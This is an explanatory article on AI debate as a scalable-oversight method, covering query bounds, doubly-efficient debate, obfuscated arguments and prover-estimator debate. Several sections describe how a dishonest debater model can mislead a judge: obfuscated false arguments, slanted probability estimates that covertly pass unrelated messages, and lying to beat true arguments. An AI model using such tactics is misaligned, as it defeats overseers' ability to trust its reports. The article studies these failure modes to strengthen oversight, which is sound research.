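Applying the method again to the new judge cannot further reduce the number of bits a judge must read. Alice could write out the new judge's few steps and Bob could point to one, but the judge would still have to read which step Bob chose, plus three more bits.

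It may also be very hard to prove that an interesting problem needs many more queries than the minimum. Proving that a problem in NP, the class whose solutions a computer can check quickly, requires log n + 6 queries would also prove that its circuits need at least 8n gates. In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that the best bound anyone had proved for a specific problem was about 5n. That November, Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI had proved much stronger bounds for algebraic circuits. Those circuits add and multiply instead of using AND and OR, so the new bounds don't directly answer this question.

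### Would flipping coins help?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that making random choices hardly reduces the number of queries a debate judge needs, although random sampling often lets inspectors check less in other settings. If the answer can depend on every one of n input bits, a judge who makes random choices and may be wrong up to a third of the time still needs at least log n − 3 queries, or about 17 for a million bits.

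The proof takes pairs of inputs that differ in one bit and have different answers. For each pair, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct a single debate that could occur with either input. Alice argues as she honestly would if the answer were 0, and Bob argues as he honestly would if it were 1. A judge who doesn't read the differing bit sees the same thing in both cases, and so must be wrong in one of them. With fewer than log n − 3 queries, the judge misses that bit in at least seven eighths of the pairs and is therefore wrong at least seven times in sixteen, which is more than a third.

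An older result seems to contradict this. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed that for any problem in PSPACE, a judge needs to read only a constant number of randomly chosen bits of the debate, however long it is. The debaters write their statements in an error-correcting code, which spreads each claim over a long string of bits. A lie then leaves traces in many places, and a few random samples will probably hit one. The judge may wrongly accept a false claim up to half the time, but can reduce that risk by sampling again.

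The two results differ in what they count: Condon and colleagues leave out the judge's reading of the question, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues count every bit of it that the judge reads. The log n limit arises because the judge must be able to reach any part of the question, so random sampling can't remove it. Which count is more useful depends on the task. The judge will have read a one-sentence question anyway, but if the question is whether a million lines of code are safe, reading it is most of the work. The older method would also suit a computer better than a person, because nobody would recognise a few bits from an error-correcting code as an argument.

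### Twenty-three bits, one judgement

A query in this theory is much smaller than a human judgement, because it reads only one bit. In a debate over a million gates, 20 of the 23 bits only identify the gate to check. A person would read those 20 together as a number of up to seven digits, such as "gate 739,204", and then decide whether the other three bits fit together, which amounts to one human judgement. Going from a million gates to a million million adds 20 queries but no further judgement, because only the gate's number gets longer, by about six digits.

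The logarithm therefore measures how the directions get longer as the task grows. The 23 queries are not 23 questions for a person, and a task a million times larger does not require asking a person 20 more. The result also doesn't measure human time, because the theory covers only the number of bits, not how hard they are to understand. Checking an AND gate takes a second or two, but a person might need an hour to decide whether one paragraph of a contract is fair.

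The debaters do most of the work. For a million million gates, Alice has to write out one value for each gate. That comes to about 125 gigabytes, which is practical to store, and the judge reads almost none of it. Bob has to find the one wrong value. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so he always can. In practice, even playing the original debate well could take longer than the age of the universe for some problems in PSPACE.

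The proof also assumes that the judge is a fixed function that everyone knows, so Alice and Bob can predict exactly how the judge will rule on any gate. No reasonable person would dispute that 1 AND 1 is 1. Human opinion doesn't work like this. In the code review debate, Alice could write out every value that a function computes, and Bob could point to a wrong one. But she could not write out the steps by which a person decides that an error message is confusing, because nobody has a circuit for that decision. Cross-examination can narrow the argument down to the message, but somebody still has to read it and give an opinion.

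Brown-Cohen and colleagues list these gaps as open problems. They ask whether the small number of queries is still enough when the debaters have limited computing power, when the debate has to include questions about human values, and when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters cannot see. They also ask whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts. Experiments that give the judge the entire debate, such as the full debates in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), cannot answer this because they don't show how well the judge would do with only one disputed step.

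Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can often win in several ways and may choose among them for another purpose. They study a version of cross-examination in which Alice estimates probabilities and small errors don't lose her the debate. She can adjust each estimate slightly to tell the judge something unrelated to the question, and the amount of information she conveys this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose an extra check for errors that persist over several rounds, which gives the judge more work.

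Reading less also limits this problem. A judge who sees only 23 bits of the debate can learn at most 23 bits from it, whatever Alice has hidden in the rest. The judge loses that protection by later reading the whole transcript.

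## Can the number of human judgements stay constant as the task grows?

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras start with the problem of training a model to draft contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so developers need to know that every passage of a very long contract is right, and only people can decide what counts as right. To avoid having experts read the whole contract, the researchers wanted a debate in which a rater sees a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

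The 2023 work treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box written O that anyone may ask a yes-or-no question. The task is a set of instructions, M, that may consult O at any step. For a contract, M could be "go through the clauses in order, ask O whether each one is acceptable, and approve the contract if they all are". An oracle can also stand for other things with hidden workings, such as a search engine or a camera. By contrast, the logarithmic bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues later proved needs a judge whose rulings everyone can predict exactly.

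### Why one debater isn't enough

In the 1990s, complexity theorists showed how a weak checker can verify a powerful computer's work without an opponent. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, a single untrusted prover can convince the checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. By the PCP theorem, the checker can test a suitably encoded solution by reading just three randomly chosen bits. Both theorems are false once the task can consult an oracle. If they held for tasks that involve human judgement, there would be little need for a second debater.

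They fail because their proofs turn logic into algebra. For example, "x AND y" becomes the product xy, which is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. The checker can then try numbers other than 0 and 1, such as x = 7, and a test at a random number will almost certainly expose a false claim. But somebody has to work out the formula at those numbers. A person can judge whether clause 12 is fair, but not whether a clause is fair when its text, written in binary, has a 7 in place of a 0 or a 1.

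The contract also shows why no method could make a single prover work in every case. Suppose Alice alone claims that 1,000 clauses are acceptable, and one of them isn't. The other 999 give no hint of which one it is, so the judge would have to ask a person about nearly all of them. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives essentially this explanation for a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that a single prover cannot work for all tasks with an oracle. Adding an opponent removes the difficulty, because Bob can name the bad clause.

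### A thousand clauses, one question

Suppose M takes T steps and uses S bits of memory. Theorem 5.1 of the 2023 work guarantees a debate with the following costs, where O(…) means "at most a fixed multiple of":

| Cost | Bound |
|---|---|
| Computing time for each honest debater | O(T log T) |
| Computing time for the judge | O(S log T) |
| Questions put to a person | O(1) |

O(1) means that the number of questions doesn't depend on T at all. In this protocol it is at most one.

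The method is the halving that Irving and colleagues used for long processes, with human judgement as one of the steps. Suppose a contract has 1,024 clauses and only clause 700 is unfair. As M goes through them, it keeps a note of how many clauses it has read and whether any has failed. Alice claims that M finishes with no failures. She must first give the note after clause 512, and she truthfully writes "no failures". The mistake must then be in the second half, so Bob picks that half. For clause 768 she again writes "no failures", which is false, and Bob picks clauses 513 to 768. After ten rounds, only clause 700 is left, and Alice's note reads "no failures" both before and after it. The judge asks a person whether clause 700 is acceptable, the person says no, and Alice loses. If the whole contract had been fair, Alice could have written a true note every time, and Bob could only have led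 the judge to a clause that a person would accept.

A contract of a million clauses takes 20 rounds instead of ten, but a person still answers one question.

The judge also has to read about log T of Alice's notes, each up to S bits long. The notes here are tiny, but a real contract needs longer ones. If clause 12 defines "delivery" unusually, later notes must include that definition, or the person asked about clause 700 may misread that clause. A computer can check much of this, but the person still has to read whatever goes into the question. With cross-examination, the judge reads only the parts relevant to the disputed step, so the bound no longer depends on S.

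"Doubly-efficient" in the title refers to both the debaters and the judge. Irving and colleagues' theorem lets debaters use unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest Alice runs M once, and an honest Bob reruns only the disputed stretches, which adds up to a small multiple of T. Each can win this way even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

### Who answers the other questions?

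Alice can write true notes only if she knows whether a person would accept each of the 1,024 clauses. Bob needs to know this too, to tell which half to attack. In the theory, both may consult O as often as they like. In practice, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras expect the debaters to predict people's answers from what they learned before and during training. Only the judge's questions go to human raters, so the debaters' predictions take no human time.

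Each training debate therefore takes at most one human judgement, whether the contract has ten clauses or 10,000. The theorem does not establish how many debates the training needs.

After training, the number of human judgements per answer falls to zero. The two models still debate each answer, and developers trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. If Bob misses a flaw, nobody outside the debate will notice it.

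### When people disagree

So far O has always given the same answer to the same question, but people don't always do this. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give the example of a researcher who wants to combine existing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Perhaps three quarters of raters would say that a particular study has such a flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat each answer from O as a random draw, which in this example is "yes" 75% of the time.

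The new protocol also stops Alice from picking a slightly lucky outcome at every step, the problem that Irving and colleagues left open. At each step, Alice states the probability of a "yes". Each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the judge adds the two and drops the whole-number part of the sum. If Alice stated 0.75 and the numbers are 0.6 and 0.7, the sum is 1.3, which leaves 0.3. This is below 0.75, so the answer at this step is "yes" and the debate moves on. Neither debater can steer the result as long as the other's number is random.

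If Bob thinks Alice's 0.75 is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge asks many raters that one question. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 0.75, and otherwise Bob wins.

How close it must be depends on how sensitive the final outcome is to small errors. Let O′ be any other oracle, with different probabilities of answering yes. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input and every O′,

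|P(M approves using O) − P(M approves using O′)| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any question)

If a single judgement decides the outcome, changing its probability by one percentage point changes the probability of the outcome by one point, so K is about 1. If ten clauses must all pass and raters accept each one with probability 0.99, the contract passes with probability 0.99^10, or 90.4%. If the probability for each clause falls by one point to 0.98, the contract passes 81.7% of the time, a drop of almost nine points. K comes close to ten when nearly everyone accepts each clause.

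Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that the judge needs O(K²) answers from raters, however long the debate. In their protocol, the judge sets d = 150K, collects 192d² ln 100 answers to the disputed question, and rules against Alice if her probability is off by 1/(4d) or more. This gives:

| What decides the outcome | K | Error at which Alice loses | Answers from raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 1 | 1/600 | 20 million |
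| Ten clauses that must all pass | 10 | 1/6,000 | 2 billion |
| 1,000 clauses that must all pass | 1,000 | 1/600,000 | 20 trillion |

So the number of judgements stays constant, but it is very large. The researchers chose their numbers to make the proof work, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones. Even so, when K = 1 the judge's estimate has to be within 1/1,200 of the truth, which would take about 1.4 million answers at 95% confidence by the usual formula for opinion polls. The honest side is also guaranteed to win only three debates in five. To be surer of the result, developers would have to repeat the debate and take the majority outcome.

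The last row of the table undermines the example that motivated the work, a contract in which every passage must be right. That task is about as sensitive as a task can be, because K grows with the number of clauses, and the number of answers grows with the square of K. Asking one rater about each of the 1,000 clauses would take only 1,000 answers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras say that their theorem saves work only when K grows more slowly than the square root of T. For the contract, one question is enough if people always agree about each clause, but the guarantee is useless if their answers vary and M asks about each clause once. Instructions that called for a majority vote on every clause would be less sensitive wherever most raters agree. The caffeine review suits the theorem better, since a small change in how raters judge each study should hardly move the average.

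### Small biases in many answers

Holland and colleagues found that Alice can hide a message in her estimates in this protocol. In one of their examples, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is, but slants her evidence to suggest that poor maintenance was to blame, even though nobody asked her about the cause.

When K = 1, she can shift each probability by almost 1/2,400 with hardly any effect on her chance of winning. Holland and colleagues' remedy, published in September 2026, lets Bob complain about the last W steps together. Shifts in the same direction add up over those steps, while random errors partly cancel, so the smallest shift that Bob can expose is 1/(d√W). The judge then has to ask raters about every step in the window, which takes

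W × 192d² ln(100W)

answers. To expose a shift of 1/2,400, W has to be 256, and the count rises from 20 million answers to about 11 billion.

The number of human answers may not stay constant. The amount that Alice can reveal grows with the length of the debate and with the square of the shift. To limit what she can reveal as debates get longer, the judge has to catch smaller shifts, so W has to grow in proportion to T, and the number of human answers again depends on the size of the task. This mainly matters for very long debates, since Alice could need a million steps or more to convey a single yes-or-no fact with a shift of 1/2,400.

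### What the debaters must be able to do

The debaters must do a great deal of work to reduce the human judgement needed. The 2023 theorems all apply only to reasoning that people could check step by step, given enough time. The honest debater must be able to produce that reasoning in full, even though a person will see very little of it. The theorems therefore don't cover answers that a model reaches but can't explain, or arguments too long to write out.

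In a further version of the protocol, the researcher only asks whether caffeine improves learning, and Alice writes the plan for finding out. She justifies each part of the plan and then carries it out. Bob may challenge a justification just as he may challenge a decision about a particular study. The number of human judgements stays the same, so the method can cover problems whose solutions are hard to find, provided that people could verify a solution after long enough reflection.

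The debaters also have to predict human judgement extremely well. In the random version with K = 1, an honest Alice must be within 1/1,200 of the true probability at every step. If exactly 75% of raters would see a flaw in a study, her estimate has to fall between 74.92% and 75.08%. DeepSeek-R1's 68% match with people in Zhou and colleagues' website test is far from that. It was an older model playing a particular person, so the gap may be smaller now, but the proof requires far greater accuracy. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge that they may be giving the debaters too much power, and ask whether the debate would still work if the debaters could consult only an approximately correct copy of the oracle.

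### Fewer steps for the debaters, more questions for people

A debater able to predict every answer might still have too many to predict. Suppose a claim rests on 99 others, each of which rests on 99 more, and so on for five rounds. The tree has about 9.5 billion leaves. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could settle such a claim with one question to the oracle, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree. In October 2026 they proposed a protocol that spares the debaters most of this work but uses more human judgements.

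In their example, an AI agent doing social science research has relied on a statistical assumption, which counts as justified if most of the 99 papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice claims that 66 of them do. If the assumption isn't justified, the true number is at most 49, so at least 17 of her 66 papers are incorrect or don't support it. Bob doesn't have to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim. Alice then has to defend that subclaim in the same way, and the process repeats until they reach one that a person can judge.

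If Alice had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, one bad paper would overturn her conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as one in 50. The rules let Bob object that the argument is too sensitive, and if he does, Alice loses immediately.

Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Bob gives each subclaim a weight. Any set of subclaims that would overturn the conclusion if they were all reversed must have a total weight of at least 1. The quantity ρ is the smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims under this condition. With 66 supporting papers, a weight of 1/17 each is enough, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. With 50, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weights. When Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong subclaims weigh at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so he picks one of them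 with probability at least 1/ρ.

After d rounds of splitting, his chance of still being on the trail of a lie is at least 1/ρ^d. One run of the debate takes one human judgement but will usually miss the lie, so the debaters have to repeat it about ρ^d log n times, where n is the length of the question. With ρ = 4 and 99 subclaims per split, a 99% chance of catching Alice takes:

| Rounds of splitting (d = L − 1) | Leaves in the tree | Human judgements |
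|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 17 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 293 |
| 5 | 9.5 billion | about 4,700 |
| 10 | 90 billion billion | about 4.8 million |

Each extra level of the tree now multiplies the number of judgements by about four, but the number stays roughly constant as the tree gets wider. If there were 9,900 papers and Alice claimed that two thirds of them supported her, ρ would still be about 4.

Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater in this protocol, whatever the other debater does and whatever the question. An honest Alice wins every run, but people still must judge them all before anyone can be confident in her answer.

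Li and colleagues proved that their protocol is close to the best possible. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the leaves are all different questions, no method that treats human judgement as an oracle can reliably find the truth with far fewer than ρ^d queries. However, this limit counts Bob's queries and the judge's together, and Bob's can be predictions, which take no human time. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a debate in which Bob predicts the answers at a few thousand leaves and brings only the most doubtful one to a person.

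The contract also does badly here. If all 1,000 clauses must be acceptable, ρ is 1,000, and catching one bad clause by choosing clauses at random would take about 4,600 judgements, far more than reading the whole contract. Li and colleagues think people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on every one of many fuzzy judgements. That seems sensible for social science, but a lawyer could reply that contracts do fail because of one clause.

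### Doing without the opponent

If an argument's conclusion still holds when some answers are wrong, the judge may not need a second debater. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The judge can then check a random sample of about 1/ε answers. Alice's claim about 66 papers out of 99 would still hold with 16 wrong answers, so ε is about 0.16. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 99 answers are wrong, and about 25 random checks would almost certainly find one. The same number of checks would be enough for 9,900 papers with the same proportional margin, so the number of human judgements stays constant without assuming that one of two AI systems is honest.

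The judge has to stop Alice from changing her answers to suit the checks. Chen and colleagues do this by making her commit to her answers beforehand, and their most efficient version relies on cryptography. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler method that works because Alice is a computer program. The judge saves her state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks the next question. Alice cannot adjust her answers to fit together because she has no record of the judge's other questions.

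Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that needs only one oracle query and no robustness, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial, a formula with a simple algebraic structure. A database can be converted into that form, but nobody knows how to convert a person's judgement.

Guan and colleagues tested rewinding on a task they could make as large as they liked. A program looked at many random sets of six pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit and took a majority vote on whether the picture showed, say, a 7. The number of votes ranged from 256 to about 67 million, yet the judge typically checked between 74 and 80 of them, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a wrong result. The votes came from an image classifier, which gives the same answer every time, so the experiment didn't test how well the method works with human raters. For the largest computations, the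 prover took about 60 times as long as it would take just to run them. The guarantee also fails if the model can store information somewhere that the judge doesn't rewind.

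## What if nobody can find the flaw in a false argument?

A debate that follows one path needs an honest debater who knows which path leads to the false claim. When Alice claimed one prime too many, Bob could count the primes in each half of the range and see which of her counts was wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described false arguments where Bob can't do this, called obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so some step must be wrong, but neither can tell which.

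Suppose Alice's argument rests on 1,000 claims that look alike. All of them have to be true, but one is false, and a person could check any of them. If Bob knew which one was false, a single human judgement would settle the debate. If he doesn't, he has to pick one at random, and the person who checks it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. Alice wins 99.9% of such debates, so training rewards her for lying. People could check 500 different claims to have an even chance of catching her, or all 1,000 to be certain, but then they are doing the bottom level of a human tree, and the debate saves them no work.

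Bob had the same trouble when the range was too large for him to count the primes, but that question was itself hard. Alice can also build an obfuscated argument about an easy question. Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is prime. It is the product of two large primes, and a computer can quickly show that it isn't prime without finding either of them. Alice says it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. She chooses X so that, as far as anyone can tell, either claim could be the false one. If Bob could reliably tell which claim was false, he could find the factors the same way, and no known method does that in a reasonable time for numbers like this.

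Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge could learn that finding factors is hard and that Bob's failure to name one therefore means little. They were more worried about arguments that give the judge no sign that a flaw would be hard to find.

### Icebergs and train tracks

False arguments whose flaws nobody could find have come up in debates between people. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how a team at OpenAI spent late 2019 looking for ways for non-experts to get correct answers from experts. In the later experiments, people debated physics questions, such as ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they would need the debaters' help.

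At first, dishonest debaters succeeded through evasion and vague wording, so the researchers changed the rules. Debaters had to state their claims explicitly. In a human version of cross-examination, they could also question an opponent's teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. A dishonest debater could still win with a long argument whose flaw nobody could locate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they studied. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so they had worked examples but no success rate.

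The honest arguments weren't much tidier. Two of them had about 30 nodes each when less than half of the tree was written out. At the end points, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most a few percentage points, such as 100% against 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

Alice can build an obfuscated argument by picking a related claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the claim is true and that it supports her answer, then repeats the process for each of those two points.

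In formal logic the recipe works exactly. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that has an even chance of being true. She claims first that A is true, and second that if A is true, so is F. If A is true, her second claim is false. If A is false, her first claim is false, and the second counts as true because logicians treat any "if" statement with a false condition as true. Exactly one of the two claims is false, and nobody knows which. She can split both again using new statements, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false, with each equally likely to be the false one.

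Bob can honestly reply that one of the claims must be wrong but he doesn't know which. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a true argument with 1,024 steps, so a judge who believes him will reject long arguments that are true, and one who doesn't will accept obfuscated ones. Spot checks hardly help, since every step of the true argument passes and so does nearly every step of the false one.

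A reader of the 2020 post suggested a second debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes called this the obvious next step but doubted it would be enough. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach is making things messy but be unable to justify that feeling to a layperson.

Iterated amplification has the same weakness. A person may split a question into subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer, and nobody can tell a bad tree of subquestions from a good one without working through all of it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if it is not too large for random checks to find a single flaw, or if it is robust enough to fail only when it has many flaws, like the claim that rested on 66 papers out of 99.

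### When the full argument is too long to write

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation because Alice must write out every step in a form that people could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that in the code review example, she must document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

An AI may not be able to give people the full argument for its answer, because that argument can be far longer than the AI's own reasoning. Suppose a model reaches its answer in 1,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person takes 1,000 smaller steps. The full argument has a million steps. If each of those needs another 1,000, it has a billion. Recursive debate was attractive because the debaters would expand only the step in dispute, which takes 2,000 steps in the first case and 3,000 in the second. But the debater challenging the answer,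 Bob, has to know which step to dispute. If his opponent, Alice, fills her 1,000 steps with answers that neither of them can verify, and one is wrong, Bob has to expand them all, which again takes a million steps.

Barnes and Christiano think this gap is common among human experts too. Experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many more answers than they could prove to a layperson, to that same confidence, in a reasonable time. Experts' concepts shorten their reasoning, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than any argument.

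The gap also limits what debate can do in theory. The proofs that debate reaches PSPACE and NEXP assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano say that if the honest debater has only polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in MA, a much smaller class. MA covers questions that a fast checker, who may flip coins, can settle by reading one written argument.

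Bob might try to show that Alice is bluffing. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice which side of some X the factors lie on. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she makes one up. But she could admit that she doesn't know, and then somebody has to show that his question is as hard as the original. For some problems, Bob can't produce a similar question with a known answer.

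### Arguments that never end

A dishonest debater might also argue forever by answering every challenge with a new claim. The usual reply is to limit the debate to D rounds. If the true answer has an argument that reaches checkable claims within D rounds, it beats any answer that takes longer to defend. The limit doesn't help when the true answer itself needs more than D rounds. But it can leave room for very large arguments, because each extra round allows for much larger ones.

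Barnes and Christiano encountered a cruder form of the tactic, in which a dishonest debater could keep steering the debate back to the same question. They made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next, and ended the debate when neither would do so. Neither rule stops an obfuscated argument, because Alice's argument has all 1,024 of its claims after ten rounds and a person can check whichever one Bob picks.

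### Giving Bob a different job

Under the older rules, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument to force a draw. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to make such an argument lose. Bob no longer has to find the false claim. He only has to say how likely each claim is:

1. Alice gives her answer to the question, and Bob states the probability that the claim in question is true.
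2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A program works out what these imply for the main claim. If they contradict Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains points from him. If they contradict it in the other direction, she loses points to him.
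5. Alice picks the subclaim whose probability she thinks is most wrong. It becomes the main claim, and they repeat the process from step 2.
6. In the last round, a person judges the claim, and Bob's probability is scored against that judgement in the same way.

In the earlier example, one of the 1,000 claims is false. Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false, that exactly one claim is wrong, and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. His probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing at step 4. She then picks a claim and says that Bob's 99.9% probability for it is too low. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the person finds the claim true and she gains 0.001 points, and in the other case she loses 0.999. Her average gain is zero, and Bob didn't need to know where the flaw was.

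An honest Alice does better. Suppose she offers ten true subclaims for a conclusion that holds if at least six of them are true. There is one round of splitting before the human check. Alice also gets a starting bonus of up to 1/4 point, proportional to the probability Bob gives her answer. The later comparisons have larger weights, 1/2 for consistency and 1 for the human check.

| What Bob does | Starting bonus | Consistency | Human check | Alice's average score |
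|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 20% for the conclusion, then tells the truth about the subclaims | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Says 20% for the conclusion and 60% for each subclaim | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

In the last row, Bob keeps his story consistent by saying there is an 80% chance that five of the ten subclaims are false. The person then finds that a subclaim is true when Bob had given it a 60% chance, and Bob is penalised for the difference between his estimate and that finding. Because Bob loses whatever Alice gains, he does best by telling the truth from the start.

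### The theorem and its correction

The main theorem in the 2025 preprint contained an error, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version in July 2026. Both versions promise two things. Completeness means that an honest Alice can secure a certain positive score whatever Bob does. In the corrected version, this is at least

1/ρ^(d + 1)

on average, where d is the number of rounds of splitting and ρ measures how sensitive her argument is to errors. Soundness means that, for any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who holds her average score to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. If she lies about a tenth of the questions, she loses about a tenth of her score. These are averages over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular one wrong.

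Completeness requires that Alice know the right answer to every subclaim and that her argument be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities cannot change the conclusion's probability much. Soundness requires neither, so the rules don't reward a false argument even if it is unstable and full of claims that nobody can settle.

The correction changed the definition of stability. The 2025 definition used conditional probabilities, the chance of each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. If each of these was off by less than ε, the conclusion's probability had to be off by less than ρε, with ρ below 1, so errors had to shrink as they moved up the tree. The corrected definition uses only each subclaim's overall probability and lets Bob link the subclaims however he likes. He could say, for instance, that there is a 5% chance that all ten are false together. Every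 subclaim is then off by five points, and so is the conclusion, so the error doesn't shrink. Under the new definition, ρ is at least 1 for any conclusion that false subclaims could overturn, and it is the same quantity as the sensitivity that Li and colleagues use. In the example with ten subclaims, five have to fail to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 10/5 = 2.

A person answers one question per debate, however deep the tree is. But as the tree gets deeper, Alice's reward for honesty becomes smaller and harder to detect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates before it gets a useful signal. If Bob simply picked one of q subclaims at random each time, as he must against an obfuscated argument under the old rules, it would need about q^d. With ten subclaims per split, the rough numbers of debates, and so of human judgements, are:

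| Rounds of splitting (d) | Random choice (10^d) | Prover-estimator debate with ρ = 2 (2^d) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 32 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 1,024 |

The training count therefore still grows exponentially with depth.

A debate needs just one human judgement only if a program can combine the subclaims. In the plainer account, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the judge decides in every round whether Bob's new probabilities are consistent with his previous one. If only a person can judge how strongly several pieces of evidence together support a conclusion, a debate with ten rounds takes about ten human judgements.

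Bob also needs a lot of computation. The proof's limit on how much he needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and impractically large for 99. Each claim therefore has to be split into only a few subclaims, which makes the tree deeper and raises the number of debates. The proof also shows only that a good enough Bob exists. Nobody could run the procedure it uses to construct him, because each step requires knowing the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. Alice and Bob must also know roughly the same things. Irving said in the comments on the 2025 post that if Alice were a much stronger model, she could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

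### True arguments that lose

Bob's defence against the 1,000 claims also works when he is lying. Suppose all 1,000 are true and Alice is honest. Bob again says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Alice picks a claim, the person finds it true, and she gains 0.001 points. With the weights from the earlier table, Bob would have lost 0.25 points to her if he had told the truth, so lying lets him defeat a true argument.

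Developers could set the weights for ρ = 1,000, the correct value for this argument. Bob would then lose more by lying than he gained. But Alice's reward for honesty would fall to a millionth of a point, and training would need about 1,000 debates to get a useful signal, which is as many judgements as checking every claim would take. Repeatedly splitting the argument in half doesn't help, because both halves have to be right. That makes ρ equal to 2 at every split, so a contract with 1,024 clauses needs ten splits and about 2^10 = 1,024 debates.

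So the protocol either rejects true arguments in which every step matters or saves no human judgements on them. Such arguments arise in mathematical proofs, long calculations and the contract that people hoped debate could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and debate only the rest. That would work for the proofs, but no computer can certify that a contract clause is fair.

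In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed a more general remedy, supporting each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and letting the majority decide. The protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. Under the corrected definition, the remedy also doesn't fix a long chain of steps, because Bob may say that several pieces of evidence fail together. An argument with ten necessary steps has ρ = 10. If nine pieces of evidence support each step, five have to fail to overturn it, and ρ rises to 10 × 9/5 = 18.

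The protocol also fails when Alice knows a true answer but cannot argue for it. Barnes mentions translation as an example. A model that has learned a language from a large amount of text may translate a sentence correctly without having a short, stable argument that the translation is right.

Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments, since it leaves the original physics examples unsolved. The problem in 2020 was telling a long true argument from a long false one, and a judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting both. Irving agreed, and this reading of the result seems right. In prover-estimator debate, Bob wins when he says there is a flaw somewhere but can't point to it, which is why the method is safe. How useful it is depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

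### A test with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play Alice and Bob. The models debated the answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages, and stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. Bob trained after every batch of debates to make his probabilities more accurate, and Alice trained after every fifth batch.

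Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without a clear upward trend, and in a sample debate he gave nearly every claim a probability of about 50%, even though he could read the passage. Alice's average reward stayed mostly below zero, and she behaved almost the same as the untrained model. Her subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

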